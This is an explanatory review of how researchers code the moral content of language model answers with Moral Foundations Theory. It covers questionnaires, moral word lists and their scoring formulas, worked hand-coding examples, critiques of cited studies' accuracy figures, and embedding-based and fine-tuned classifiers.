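# Coding the moral content of language model outputs: Moral Foundations Theory and its rivals

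## What is being coded, and the categories of Moral Foundations Theory

A user who asks a large language model a moral question, such as whether to report a colleague, usually gets a recommendation with reasons. Researchers who want to describe what the model values can sort those reasons into categories, which social scientists call coding. A coding scheme is a fixed set of categories with rules for assigning them to text. An instrument is the tool that applies the scheme, which can be a word list, a trained classifier, or a prompt that has a second language model label the text. Many studies of language models borrow their categories from Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), the social psychology theory that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitions rather than on a single principle such as justice. The original five intuitions were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

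### Why researchers read the text

One simpler method is to give a model dilemmas with fixed options and count its choices. The count is easy to reproduce, but it leaves out the reasons. One model may advise a nurse to report a drunk surgeon because patients could die, and another because hospital rules require it. The two may well give different advice about a rule that protects nobody.

Researchers can also give a model a questionnaire written for people. In an early example, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave GPT-3 and PaLM a standard MFT questionnaire, asking each question 50 times and taking the majority answer as the model's own. Such answers may not predict what a model writes outside a test. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues compared two value profiles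 for each of eight open models, one based on questionnaire ratings and the other on the probability that the model assigned to ready-made replies to real user queries. Two questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaire and reply profiles was only about 0.3, and it was slightly negative for one model. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which of the replies they identified with, so mismatched test material alone does not explain the gap. Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the wording of questionnaire items, which makes plain which value each item measures. When they disguised the items, the models' answers became less consistent. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's general list of values, which includes power and hedonism, so its result applies to MFT only by analogy.

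A smaller comparison in *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did use MFT, testing two models from 2023 with moral-judgment items, MFT questionnaires and open prompts. Both models scored near the maximum on the first two and much lower on the open prompts. Yao and colleagues interpret this gap as the difference between knowing the approved answer and acting on it. But the open prompts posed different situations, so some of the drop may have occurred because those situations were harder.

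Coding has risks too. Song and colleagues considered labelling free answers but decided against it because they regard such labels as highly prone to error. *Value Portrait* (2025), which describes the dataset they used instead, gives annotator bias and stereotyped readings as reasons why values in text are hard to label. Coding has the advantage of working on the words a user will actually read, but it introduces error into the final percentages, which researchers have to measure.

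Researchers code three main kinds of text: justifications, advice and value tags. A justification is a short explanation that follows a verdict. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong an act was from 0 to 4, allowed a comment on the next line, and scored the comments for moral language. Advice is longer and messier because it mixes a recommendation with reasons, conditions and tact. The queries in *Value Portrait* come from chat logs, advice forums and the newspaper column Dear Abby. Value tags are short names, such as "honesty" or "family duty", that a person or a model attaches to an answer. Yao and colleagues use something close to tags as an intermediate step. A large model first names the idea in a response, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a smaller model then matches it to a value on a list, in this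 case achievement.

### The theory and its five foundations

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first stated MFT in *Intuitive ethics* (2004). They proposed that people are born ready to feel quick flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of social events, and that cultures build their differing virtues on these reactions. To find the patterns, they took five works (two on human universals, two on cultural variation and one on other primates). They listed the situations that each work describes people or chimpanzees as judging good or bad, and counted how many works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity on separate grounds, tracing it to the disgust that protects people from disease. They listed loyalty among the virtues of hierarchy, not yet as a category of its own.

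On their account, each intuition has an original trigger and a much wider set of current triggers. Concern for suffering evolved in response to the distress of one's own child, and now baby seals on television also trigger it. A coder therefore cannot rely on the evolutionary explanation alone, because the triggers that appear in text are the modern ones.

In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) gave loyalty its own category, which produced the familiar five foundations. Each foundation has a virtue pole for upholding it and a vice pole for violating it. The violations in the table below come from the test vignettes that Kirgis reproduces.

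| Foundation (virtue / vice) | Concern | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Suffering and the protection of the vulnerable | A teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness / cheating | Reciprocity, justice, honest dealing | A student copies a classmate's answers in an exam |
| Loyalty / betrayal | The cohesion of one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
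| Authority / subversion | Respect for rank, duty and tradition | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders |
| Sanctity / degradation (also called purity) | Contamination, bodily and spiritual | A man has sex with a frozen chicken and then cooks it |

Graham and colleagues sort the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals directly. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, because they bind people to groups, roles and duties. In their American data, liberals relied more on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly. This is why researchers often interpret a language model's MFT profile as a sign of political slant.

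It is less clear whether the two groups describe language models. Across the models Kirgis tested, average ratings for loyalty, authority and sanctity rose and fell together, as the theory predicts, but care did not correlate strongly with fairness and instead correlated with sanctity and authority. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested for the split using linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, one for each foundation. The probes gave no evidence of the split, but the test was too weak to rule it out. The categories allow only ten distinct splits, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is therefore sensible for coders to report each foundation separately and to treat any "individualizing" or "binding" total as relying on an extra assumption.

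Haidt later proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, with oppression as its vice pole, to cover resentment of domination. In one vignette for it, a man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party. Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Being Equal*, found in a national American sample that proportionality (people get what they have earned) and equity were distinct from the original foundations. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, then used data from 25 populations to replace fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. This matters for coding because "everyone should get the same" and "she did the work, so she should get more" have the same label under the old scheme but different labels under the new one, and the two principles can conflict. It also means that a study of "six foundations" may have either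 added liberty or split fairness. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, confuse these revisions when they describe the newer 36-item questionnaire as the old one plus liberty, since its extra scale comes from dividing fairness. Researchers still dispute how many foundations there are.

The theory suggests two cautions. Graham and colleagues describe foundations as psychological systems that make some moral arguments more appealing than others, and insist that they are not values or virtues. A coder who labels a sentence "care" is therefore describing the sentence, and the label is not evidence that the model has anything like compassion. Haidt and Joseph hold that people mostly judge by emotion first and give reasons afterward. If something similar is true of a language model, its justifications show which considerations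 it offers to readers, but not what produced the verdict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this concern, listing among earlier findings a "moral mimicry" in which models fit their justifications to the identity they attribute to the user.

### The questionnaire and the vignettes

Two survey instruments recur in this literature, and studies often report scores from one of them alongside coded text. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), is about abstract principles. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone was denied their rights are to judging right and wrong. In the second part, they agree or disagree with statements, such as one that ranks compassion for the suffering as the most crucial virtue. Each foundation has six scored items. On the 2008 form, by Graham, Haidt and Nosek,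 scores for each foundation range from 0 to 30, and the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care and 12.6 on sanctity.

In the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), published in 2015, respondents read 132 one-sentence scenes like those in the table and rate how wrong each act is on a five-point scale. The scenes include concrete violations of liberty, which the MFQ lacks, as well as of the other foundations, and some merely odd acts, such as insisting on an old rotary phone, as a control. A scene stayed in the set only if at least 60 percent of raters picked the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong. Even so, an average of only 69 percent of raters chose care for the retained care scenes. Those scenes were written to violate only one foundation, so we should not expect better agreement on ordinary advice.

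The two instruments can give different results for the same model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier findings of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles a model accepts and its judgments of concrete cases.

### What a label can mean

When a coder marks a passage "loyalty", the mark could mean that the text mentions loyalty, treats it as relevant to the question, endorses it, or bases its verdict on it. The invented sentence "Loyalty to a friend is a fine thing, but it cannot excuse hiding a forged safety certificate" does the first three, but its verdict goes against loyalty. A researcher would therefore record a case of loyalty when counting mentions, relevance or endorsement, but not when counting deciding reasons.

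The readings also differ for single words and sentences. Graham and Haidt dropped "just" from the first MFT word list because it more often means "only" than "fair", and in that sense it has no moral relevance. A text can also treat a value as relevant in order to reject it. In the same study, the team counted foundation words in 69 Unitarian (liberal) and 34 Southern Baptist (conservative) sermons. One Unitarian preacher told the congregation not to let any church or government authority dictate their beliefs, and the sentence added to the count for authority.

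To check how much this mattered, the team took the 23 words that contributed most to the difference between the two denominations and collected all 3,281 uses with their surrounding sentences. Raters who did not know a passage's origin scored it 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it did neither. By raw count, the liberal sermons used more loyalty words (0.52 percent of all words against 0.22), which contradicted the theory. But the conservative sermons scored higher on endorsement of loyalty (0.44 against 0.26), because liberal preachers often used words like "group" and "individual" to argue for independence from the group. The second analysis covers only the words that contributed most to the difference, so it is not a complete recount. Still, it shows that how often a text uses a foundation's words can be a poor guide to whether it endorses that foundation.

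The same distinction appears in questionnaire research. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed MFQ answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted the answers much better when it treated the relevance items and the agreement items as separate kinds.

Coders can also easily confuse endorsement of a foundation with its virtue and vice poles. "He betrayed his own brother" belongs to the vice pole of loyalty because it describes a violation, but the speaker upholds loyalty by condemning that violation. A coder who treats vice words as rejection of the foundation will record the opposite of the speaker's view in such sentences.

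### One label or several, and how to score an instrument

Zangari and colleagues describe the two basic coding formats. In single-label coding, each text gets exactly one category. In multi-label coding, each text gets a string of zeros and ones, one digit per category, so (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) means that care and fairness are present and the other three are not. Five foundations allow five single-label codings but 2⁵ = 32 multi-label ones, including the all-zero string for a text with no moral content. A researcher can also give the virtue and vice poles separate digits, which makes ten. Single-label coding forces a coder to name the main theme and discards any others, though advice rarely has only one.

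Researchers judge an instrument by comparing its labels with those of human coders, one foundation at a time. In an invented example, human coders find loyalty in 20 of 200 model answers.

| | Coders: loyalty | Coders: no loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument: loyalty | 15 | 15 |
| Instrument: no loyalty | 5 | 165 |

Precision is the share of the instrument's loyalty labels that are right: 15 of 30, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the true loyalty cases that it finds: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

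F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60,

which stays low if either of them is low. Plain accuracy would mislead here. The instrument agrees with the coders on 180 of 200 answers, or 90 percent, and so would an instrument that never assigned loyalty to anything.

F1 depends on the base rate, the share of texts to which the category truly applies. If the same instrument coded a collection where half of the answers involve loyalty, its precision would rise to 0.90 and its F1 to about 0.82, even though its recall and false alarm rate had not changed. F1 scores for a common foundation and a rare one, or from two different collections, are therefore not directly comparable.

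Many instruments give each text a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cut-off. AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, measures how well the scores rank the texts. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen loyalty text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without loyalty, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean the instrument orders 3,060 of them correctly. AUC does not depend on the base rate, but an instrument with a good AUC can still produce bad labels if the user chooses the wrong cut-off.

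### A short answer, coded by hand

The following dilemma and answer are invented. The user writes: "Your brother has been taking money from the till of the family shop. Do you tell your father?" The model answers:

> "Tell your father. The money belongs to the whole family, and it is unfair to the staff whose hours were cut to cover the loss. Speak to your brother first, so that he can own up and is not humiliated."

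Two careful coders label an answer using the five foundations, and each may assign more than one. The first codes only the reasons the answer states, while the second also codes what the situation plainly involves.

| Foundation | Words that bear on it | Stated reasons only | Reasons and situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | "is not humiliated" | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | "unfair to the staff" | 1 | 1 |
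| Loyalty | "the whole family" | 0 | 1 |
| Authority | "Tell your father" | 0 | 1 |
| Sanctity | none | 0 | 0 |

Fairness is the label a coder can assign most confidently, because it is named and endorsed in the answer and is the basis for the verdict. Care can be assigned almost as confidently, but the concern to spare the brother humiliation affects only how to tell the father, not whether to tell him. A coder might also find care in the answer's second sentence, since staff who lose hours lose income, but their loss is presented as an injustice rather than as suffering.

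Whether loyalty applies is debatable. "The money belongs to the whole family" can be a point about ownership, in which case taking the money is cheating and falls under fairness, or about a son who puts himself before his group, which falls under loyalty. The question also raises the idea that one does not inform on a brother, but this is missing from the answer. A coder who reads both could mark loyalty as relevant but overruled, while one who reads only the answer would see no trace of loyalty to the brother.

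Whether to code the answer for Authority depends on how one reads the father's role. He is a parent and presumably runs the shop, so bringing him the matter looks like deference to the head of the household. But the answer does not say that he is owed obedience or that the decision is his, and the sentence may mention him only because the user asked about him.

The newer split of fairness into proportionality and equality would give coders one more point to disagree on. Staff who pay for a loss they did not cause have a complaint about proportionality, while the family's shared claim to the money sounds closer to equality.

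When each coder assigns a single label, both choose fairness. When they can assign several, they disagree on two of the five foundations, authority and loyalty. This disagreement matters for conclusions because the first coder's labels are all individualizing, while half of the second coder's are binding. Neither coder was careless. A written rule such as "code only reasons stated in the text" would resolve the disagreement about authority, but not the one about loyalty, where it is unclear which category a stated reason belongs to. That depends on how the scheme defines its categories.

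Two rival theories draw the boundaries of morality differently. Under morality-as-cooperation (MAC), morals are solutions to seven recurrent problems of cooperation. Under the theory of dyadic morality (TDM), people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient.

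## Scoring text with moral word lists

The oldest tool for applying MFT to text is the word list, or dictionary. Each entry pairs a word with a foundation, and a program counts how often the entries occur in a text. The method needs no training data, and anyone can look up which words produced a score. Researchers mostly use the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), its second version (MFD 2.0) and the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD). None of them covers liberty, so *LML* (2024) provides a separate list for it.

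### Where the words come from

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt compiled the MFD by hand. They searched thesauruses, talked to colleagues, and kept the words they thought expressed upholding or violating a foundation. The list has a virtue and a vice category for each foundation, plus one for general moral words. Many entries are stems, such as "venerat*", which matches both "venerated" and "veneration". Graham and colleagues first used the list on the sermons described earlier, where human readers had to correct the result for loyalty.

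Published sizes for the MFD vary because people count different things. *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021) gives 156 whole words and 168 stems, or 324 entries, including the general words. Some publications give about 295, perhaps because they leave the general words out. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) count 325 entries, but they score texts with a 591-entry version that spells out the possible endings of each stem and omits the general words.

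Jeremy Frimer and colleagues built MFD 2.0 from a short list of typical words for each category. They found near neighbours of these words using a word embedding, a model that represents words as points in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. They then chose by hand which neighbours to keep. According to Provalis Research, which sells text-analysis software, this raised the average number of words per category from about 32 to about 210.

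Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, and Zangari and colleagues report that MFD 2.0 has 2,014 words, while Nguyen and colleagues report 2,104, and 2,103 also appears in the literature. Ten categories of about 210 words make about 2,100, so 2,014 is probably 2,104 with two digits swapped. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of the lists implies slightly fewer distinct words, about 2,040, which would be expected if some words belong to two categories.

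To validate MFD 2.0, its makers recruited more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to each write about 100 words on one of the ten categories. A word-count program measured what share of each essay's words came from each category's list. Provalis Research reports that the new lists had higher average validity than the old ones. But this is an easy test, because people asked to write about loyalty will probably use the word "loyalty", whereas people giving advice often appeal to a value without naming it.

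The eMFD came from a team led by Frederic Hopp, who left the choice of words to a crowd. The team took 1,010 news articles and recruited 854 online annotators. Each annotator received articles together with one foundation, and highlighted the passages that expressed it. After the team dropped annotators who had spent too little time, 557 people and 63,958 highlights remained. The weight of a word for a foundation is then a simple proportion:

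weight = times annotators looking for that foundation highlighted the word / times they saw it

The word "suffer", for example, has a care weight of 0.32 because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32 percent of the time. Every word has five such weights, one per foundation, and five sentiment scores between −1 and +1, which give the average tone of the highlighted passages containing it. The sentiment scores replace the virtue and vice categories of the older lists. Most sources say the eMFD has 3,270 words, and the figure 3,207 looks like another pair of swapped digits. Zangari and colleagues describe it as a dictionary of 35,985 text samples, but that number appears to be a count of highlights.

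The eMFD's makers tested it on 1,985 news articles that the annotators had not seen. Its scores separated partisan news outlets more clearly than the older lists' scores did. They also explained more of the variation in how often people shared an article on Facebook, though still only 2.9 percent, against 0.8 percent for the MFD and 0.7 percent for MFD 2.0. None of these tests measured whether the eMFD labels an individual text as a human coder would, and its makers advise caution with short texts.

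The table shows some real entries, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce.

| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD (among the highest weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | compassion, benefit, fight | empathized, mother, nurse | tortured, pocket, drivers |
| Fairness | impartial, balance, constant | equity, liar, trust | rigged, steal, tariffs |
| Loyalty | ally, familial, joint | group, kinship, wife | betrayal, wing, legislators |
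| Authority | obey, lawful, protest | boss, father, police | rebellion, elect, throwing |
| Sanctity | chaste, germ, exploitation | catholic, organic, waste | sacred, swamp, tissue |

The last column shows the effect of the source material. The articles date from around the 2016 American election, so "swamp" probably got its sanctity weight from the campaign slogan "drain the swamp". Because annotators highlight whole passages, a word also gains weight from the words around it, which may be why "drivers" counts toward care. A list with these weights may not suit advice about a family or a job.

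### From text to score

A scoring program first tokenizes the text (splits it into words). It then puts the words in lower case and usually deletes punctuation and stop words, very common words such as "the" and "to". sanlab-ntu's *eMFDscore*, a copy of a free Python library that works with all three lists, does these steps automatically.

Next the program looks up each remaining word. This is simple with the MFD, which uses stems, but MFD 2.0 lists whole words and covers their forms unevenly. It includes every form of "desecrate" but has "deify" without "deified". Nguyen and colleagues therefore look up both the word and its dictionary form. A word can also count for two foundations, as "exploit" does for care and sanctity in the MFD.

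For the MFD and MFD 2.0, the program adds one to a foundation's count at every match and then divides by the length of the text:

score for a foundation = matching words for that foundation / all words

A loyalty score of 0.05 means that 5 percent of the words are loyalty words. Without dividing by text length, long texts would seem more moral than short ones. Nguyen and colleagues studied 6,800 posts about family conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They found that the number of matches rose with length, with correlations of 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. The 0.98 correlation means that the eMFD matches a nearly constant share of the words in any post, regardless of how much the post has to do with morality. Dividing by length removed these strong correlations, which matters when researchers compare models whose outputs differ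 in length.

Scoring with the eMFD replaces the count with an average of weights:

score for a foundation = sum of the matched words' weights for it / number of matched words

Here the divisor is the number of matched words, not the length of the text. If "suffer" is the only match, the care score is 0.32, whether the text has ten words or five hundred. The eMFDscore library therefore also reports the ratio of moral to non-moral words. The GDELT Project's news-monitoring service, which applies the eMFD, likewise provides a count of matched words that users can divide by article length, according to its announcement, *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!*

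The library averages the sentiment scores in the same way and presents a positive result as upholding a foundation and a negative one as violating it. But the scores measure the tone of the news passages in which a word occurred. A speaker who condemns a betrayal will tend to get a negative loyalty score, so sentiment cannot replace a judgment about whether the speaker endorses the foundation.

### Shares that hide amounts

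Simmons used a different divisor. The study prompted models to explain why an act was moral or immoral, sometimes after assigning them a political identity, and needed an estimate of how likely the resulting text was to express each foundation. Simmons merged the virtue and vice words of each foundation and then divided each foundation's score by the total for all five:

P(f) = w_f / (w_care + w_fairness + w_loyalty + w_authority + w_sanctity)

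Here w_f is the number of matching words for foundation f or, with the eMFD, the sum of their weights. The five results add up to 1, so they describe the mix of foundations in a text but no longer show how much moral language it contains. Three invented answers of 200 words each illustrate this.

| Answer | Authority words | Care words | Authority per word | Authority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
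| A | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.50 |

Answer A could be a set of practical tips that uses the word "obey" once, yet authority words make up the same share of its moral words as in B, which uses them twenty times. Answer C has as much authority language as B, but its share is half as large because it also discusses care. A falling share can therefore mean that a model uses less authority language or that it uses more language about other moral concerns.

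Short texts make the problem worse. Simmons stopped each answer after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and a text of that length may contain only one or two moral words. With two matches, the only possible shares are 0, 0.5 and 1. Averaging over thousands of answers smooths out these jumps, but an answer with one match still counts as much as one with ten.

If an answer contains no listed words, the formula divides zero by zero. A researcher then has to drop the answer or assign it an arbitrary value, and dropping it limits the final profile to answers in which the model used listed words. Reporting the density of moral words next to the shares is an easy way to avoid being misled.

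### The family-shop answer, word by word

The invented answer about the brother and the till has 40 words, one of which, "father", is an authority entry in MFD 2.0. Suppose the list also counts "unfair" as fairness and "family" as loyalty, and that nothing else matches. The assumption about "family" fits the documented loyalty entries "kinship" and "wife". Under these assumptions, authority, fairness and loyalty each score 1/40 = 0.025, while care and sanctity score zero. Simmons's formula gives each of the three a share of one third. Without "family", authority and fairness would each have half.

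A typical stop-word list would leave only 14 of the 40 words, and dividing by 14 instead of 40 would raise each score from 0.025 to about 0.07. Two studies that use the same moral word list can therefore report quite different densities for the same text if only one of them removes stop words.

Both human coders in the earlier example assigned care and fairness but disagreed about loyalty and authority. The word list misses care because the answer expresses concern for the brother's dignity without using a listed word. It also gives authority the same score as fairness, although fairness is the answer's main reason.

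The authority score also depends on which parent runs the shop. In MFD 2.0, "mother" is a care entry, so if the user had asked about telling their mother, the same advice would score 0.025 for care and zero for authority. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in the Reddit posts, where MFD 2.0 gave the 1,472 posts containing "father" higher authority scores and lower care scores than the 2,180 containing "mother". They attribute the difference to the social bias of the experts who compiled the list. If MFD 2.0 were used to study how a language model treats mothers and fathers, the list itself would introduce a difference.

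The eMFD gives a flatter picture. In the table below, all the weights are invented, and four words match.

| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| family | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| unfair | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| loss | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| **Average** | **0.16** | **0.17** | **0.14** | **0.12** | **0.09** |

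Fairness scores slightly higher than the other foundations, and even sanctity gets a score although nothing in the answer concerns purity. A researcher who wants a single label can use the foundation with the highest average, but here that choice depends on a difference of 0.01. Assigning several labels requires a cut-off, and researchers need texts coded by people to choose it sensibly.

### A test on six models' justifications

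In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) applied word lists to moral justifications written by language models. They gave 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3 five times, in different orders. The models rated how wrong each act was and justified each rating in one sentence, producing 2,700 justifications. Each vignette depicts the violation of one foundation, so the team could check whether an instrument assigned that foundation to the justification.

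The team tried three methods. Choosing the foundation with the most matching words from their own keyword list gave the intended foundation in 56.0 percent of cases. Choosing the foundation with the highest average weight in the eMFD did so in 56.7 percent. A hybrid method did so in 88.1 percent, and the team used only the hybrid to analyze the justifications.

The hybrid's 88.1 percent accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because most of its labels were correct by definition. The team called a justification "easy" if the keyword list had already given it the intended label, and kept that label. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model of which words go with which label, on the 1,903 easy cases and used it to label the 797 hard ones. The overall accuracy amounts to about 2,379 correct labels out of 2,700, so the classifier labeled about 476 of the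 hard cases correctly, or 60 percent. Assigning each hard case one of the six foundations at random would have given the hybrid an overall accuracy of about 75 percent.

Nobody could use this procedure on new text, because sorting cases into easy and hard requires knowing the right answer beforehand. The 60 percent may also be too high, because each vignette occurs 30 times in the data, so the classifier had probably seen similarly worded justifications of the same scenes during training.

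Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. If the keyword list was right in 56.0 percent of cases, there should be 1,512 easy cases instead of 1,903, and the classifier's accuracy on the hard ones would be 73 percent. Oliver and colleagues also report that the hybrid found between 88.8 and 94.2 percent of the cases of each foundation, but that its overall accuracy was between 61.8 and 76.4 percent, depending on the model. They explain the gap by saying that small errors in each category accumulate. But when every text has exactly one correct label, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the shares found in each category, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them, 88.8 percent. Even an overall accuracy of 88.1 percent would be too low.

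The same study reports a second set of recall figures, which are far lower for some foundations. Across the six models, average recall was 81.8 percent for care and fairness, 45.8 percent for loyalty and 32.3 percent for sanctity. If these figures are right, the instrument misses most sanctity cases, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the models seldom reason in terms of sanctity. This result would look just like the common finding that language models favour care and fairness.

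The eMFD result needs a correction in the other direction, because some vignettes describe violations of liberty, and the eMFD has no category for these. The recall figures for liberty are consistent with 11 such vignettes, or 330 of the 2,700 justifications. The eMFD's 1,531 or so correct labels would then all come from the other 2,370, an accuracy of about 65 percent. This is still modest for single sentences about scenes written to violate only one foundation.

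Some of the apparent errors may be correct labels. If a model objects to a betrayal because it hurt somebody, a list that labels this justification "care" has coded it correctly, even though the vignette was about loyalty. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that low recall can mean that the wording drifts toward another foundation. Such drift would be an important result for a study of what models value. People would have to code the justifications to separate drift from the word list's errors, but in Oliver and colleagues' study, human coders labelled only the models' short descriptions of their own religion, politics and personality.

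### Errors to expect in model answers

Oliver and colleagues list negation, idioms and specialist terms among the eMFD's weaknesses. "There is no harm in telling him" contains a care word but expresses no concern about harm. Many stop-word lists include "not", so the program may delete the negation before it matches any words. This distorts a measure of endorsement more than a count of mentions. In the family-shop answer, a list that counts "humiliated" as a harm word would record the vice pole of care, although the advice is meant to spare the brother.

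Counting words also ignores who did what to whom, so "the son cheated his father" and "the father cheated his son" get the same score. The eMFDscore library can optionally analyse a sentence's grammar and list the moral verbs for which someone is the agent or the target. But it starts from the named people and organisations in the text, and advice about "your brother" may not name any.

Many words have several senses, but a word list scores them all the same way. The MFD counts "safe" as a care word, even in advice to lock the takings in the safe. The same list counts a joint bank account toward loyalty and a constant temperature toward fairness. In MFD 2.0, organic vegetables and a waste of time both count toward sanctity. Workplace advice is especially prone to these errors because "boss" is an authority entry and "group" and "organization" are loyalty entries. A model that tells a user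 to defy the boss still scores for authority. *Morality Codebook*, a set of instructions for people who code keywords in song lyrics, warns that words such as "peace" and "respect" belong to different foundations in different contexts. Human coders can take the context into account, but MFD 2.0 always counts "respect" toward authority, even in "respect her wishes".

Other texts make a moral point without using any listed word. "She threw him under the bus" describes a betrayal, and "Own up before somebody else pays for it" appeals to honesty and fairness. A list that has no match for either sentence scores both zero on every foundation, as it would a text with no moral content. Word lists can also detect a foundation that a text doesn't invoke. Nguyen and colleagues describe a post of about 140 words on a sister's drug addiction, in which MFD 2.0 detected authority because the sister "refuses"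 help. Researchers who record a foundation as present after a single match will make this error often in long answers.

Models also tend to repeat the user's words, and the program counts them as the model's own. In the family-shop example, the user's question already contains "father" and "family", so two of the three matches are copied. Ignoring words from the question leaves only "unfair", which agrees with the single label that both human coders chose. This correction can go too far, though, because it also removes loyalty words that the model repeats from the user but uses as reasons in its own argument. It is safer to report the scores with and without the copied words.

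Chatbots' stock cautionary phrases can also distort the scores. If a model ends every answer with "If anyone is at risk of harm, contact the police," this adds one care word and one authority word to each answer under MFD 2.0, whatever the question was. Closing with "I respect your decision" adds an authority word, even though the sentence leaves the decision to the user. Oliver and colleagues told their models not to hedge, so their accuracy figures do not reflect this kind of error. A researcher can estimate its size by scoring the same model's answers to questions with no moral content, and can delete sentences that recur almost word for word across unrelated answers before scoring.

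## Scoring text with classifiers and prompted language models

A word list can't detect a moral point made in words that aren't on the list. Newer tools can score any sentence because they define a foundation by the embeddings of a few typical words, by questionnaire items, by thousands of labelled examples, or by an instruction to a language model.

### Comparing a text with seed words or questionnaire items

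Distributed Dictionary Representation (DDR) reduces the word list to a few seed words per foundation. It uses a word embedding, as the makers of MFD 2.0 did, and treats each word's position in it as a vector (a list of numbers). The program averages the vectors of the seed words, averages the vectors of the words in the text, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

score(f) = (t · s_f) / (‖t‖ × ‖s_f‖)

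Here t is the average vector of the text, s_f is the average vector of the seed words for foundation f, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. Scores run from −1 to 1. For the invented vectors t = (1, 3) and s_f = (3, 1), the score is 6 / (√10 × √10) = 0.6.

Every word in the text now contributes, so "humiliated" can raise the care score without being a seed word. But words that have nothing to do with morality contribute too, and averaging discards word order. Opposites such as "loyal" and "disloyal" also tend to have similar vectors, because people use them in similar sentences. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a method of this kind on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.59 for every foundation, which is barely better than guessing and worse than the word lists. Other seed words might have done better, but they are known to be hard to choose well.

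Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR) replaces the seed words with the items of a questionnaire such as the MFQ. A language model turns each item and each text into a single vector that reflects the whole sentence, and the foundation's score is the average cosine similarity between the text and its items. This ties the score to a published psychological measure. However, two sentences can have similar vectors because they are about the same thing, even if they disagree. One MFQ item for loyalty is the statement that people should stand by relatives who have done wrong. The family-shop answer is about the same subject but disagrees with the item, since it advises telling the father about the brother's theft. CCR therefore measures relevance better than endorsement.

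Vec-tionaries start from a weighted list such as the eMFD. For each foundation, an optimization procedure looks for a direction in the embedding space along which the listed words fall roughly in the order of their weights. Any other word then gets a weight from its position along that direction. This extends the list to nearly the whole vocabulary, but errors in the original weights also affect the new ones. For example, the high sanctity weight of "swamp" will pull the sanctity direction toward words used in similar ways.

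### Classifiers trained on labelled text

A supervised classifier learns to recognise a moral foundation from texts that people have labelled. Researchers usually take a language model trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The model represents each word based on the words around it, so it can distinguish "safe" in "keep her safe" from "safe" in "lock it in the safe".

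Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer, a classifier consisting of five fine-tuned copies of the language model RoBERTa, one per foundation. They pooled 34,987 tweets, 34,262 news sentences (from the articles behind the eMFD) and 17,886 Reddit comments, all labelled in earlier projects. They merged each foundation's virtue and vice poles and counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. On held-out texts from the same three sources, Mformer reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85, against 0.76 to 0.81 for a simpler statistical model. It also did not reproduce the difference that MFD 2.0 introduces between posts about mothers and posts about fathers.

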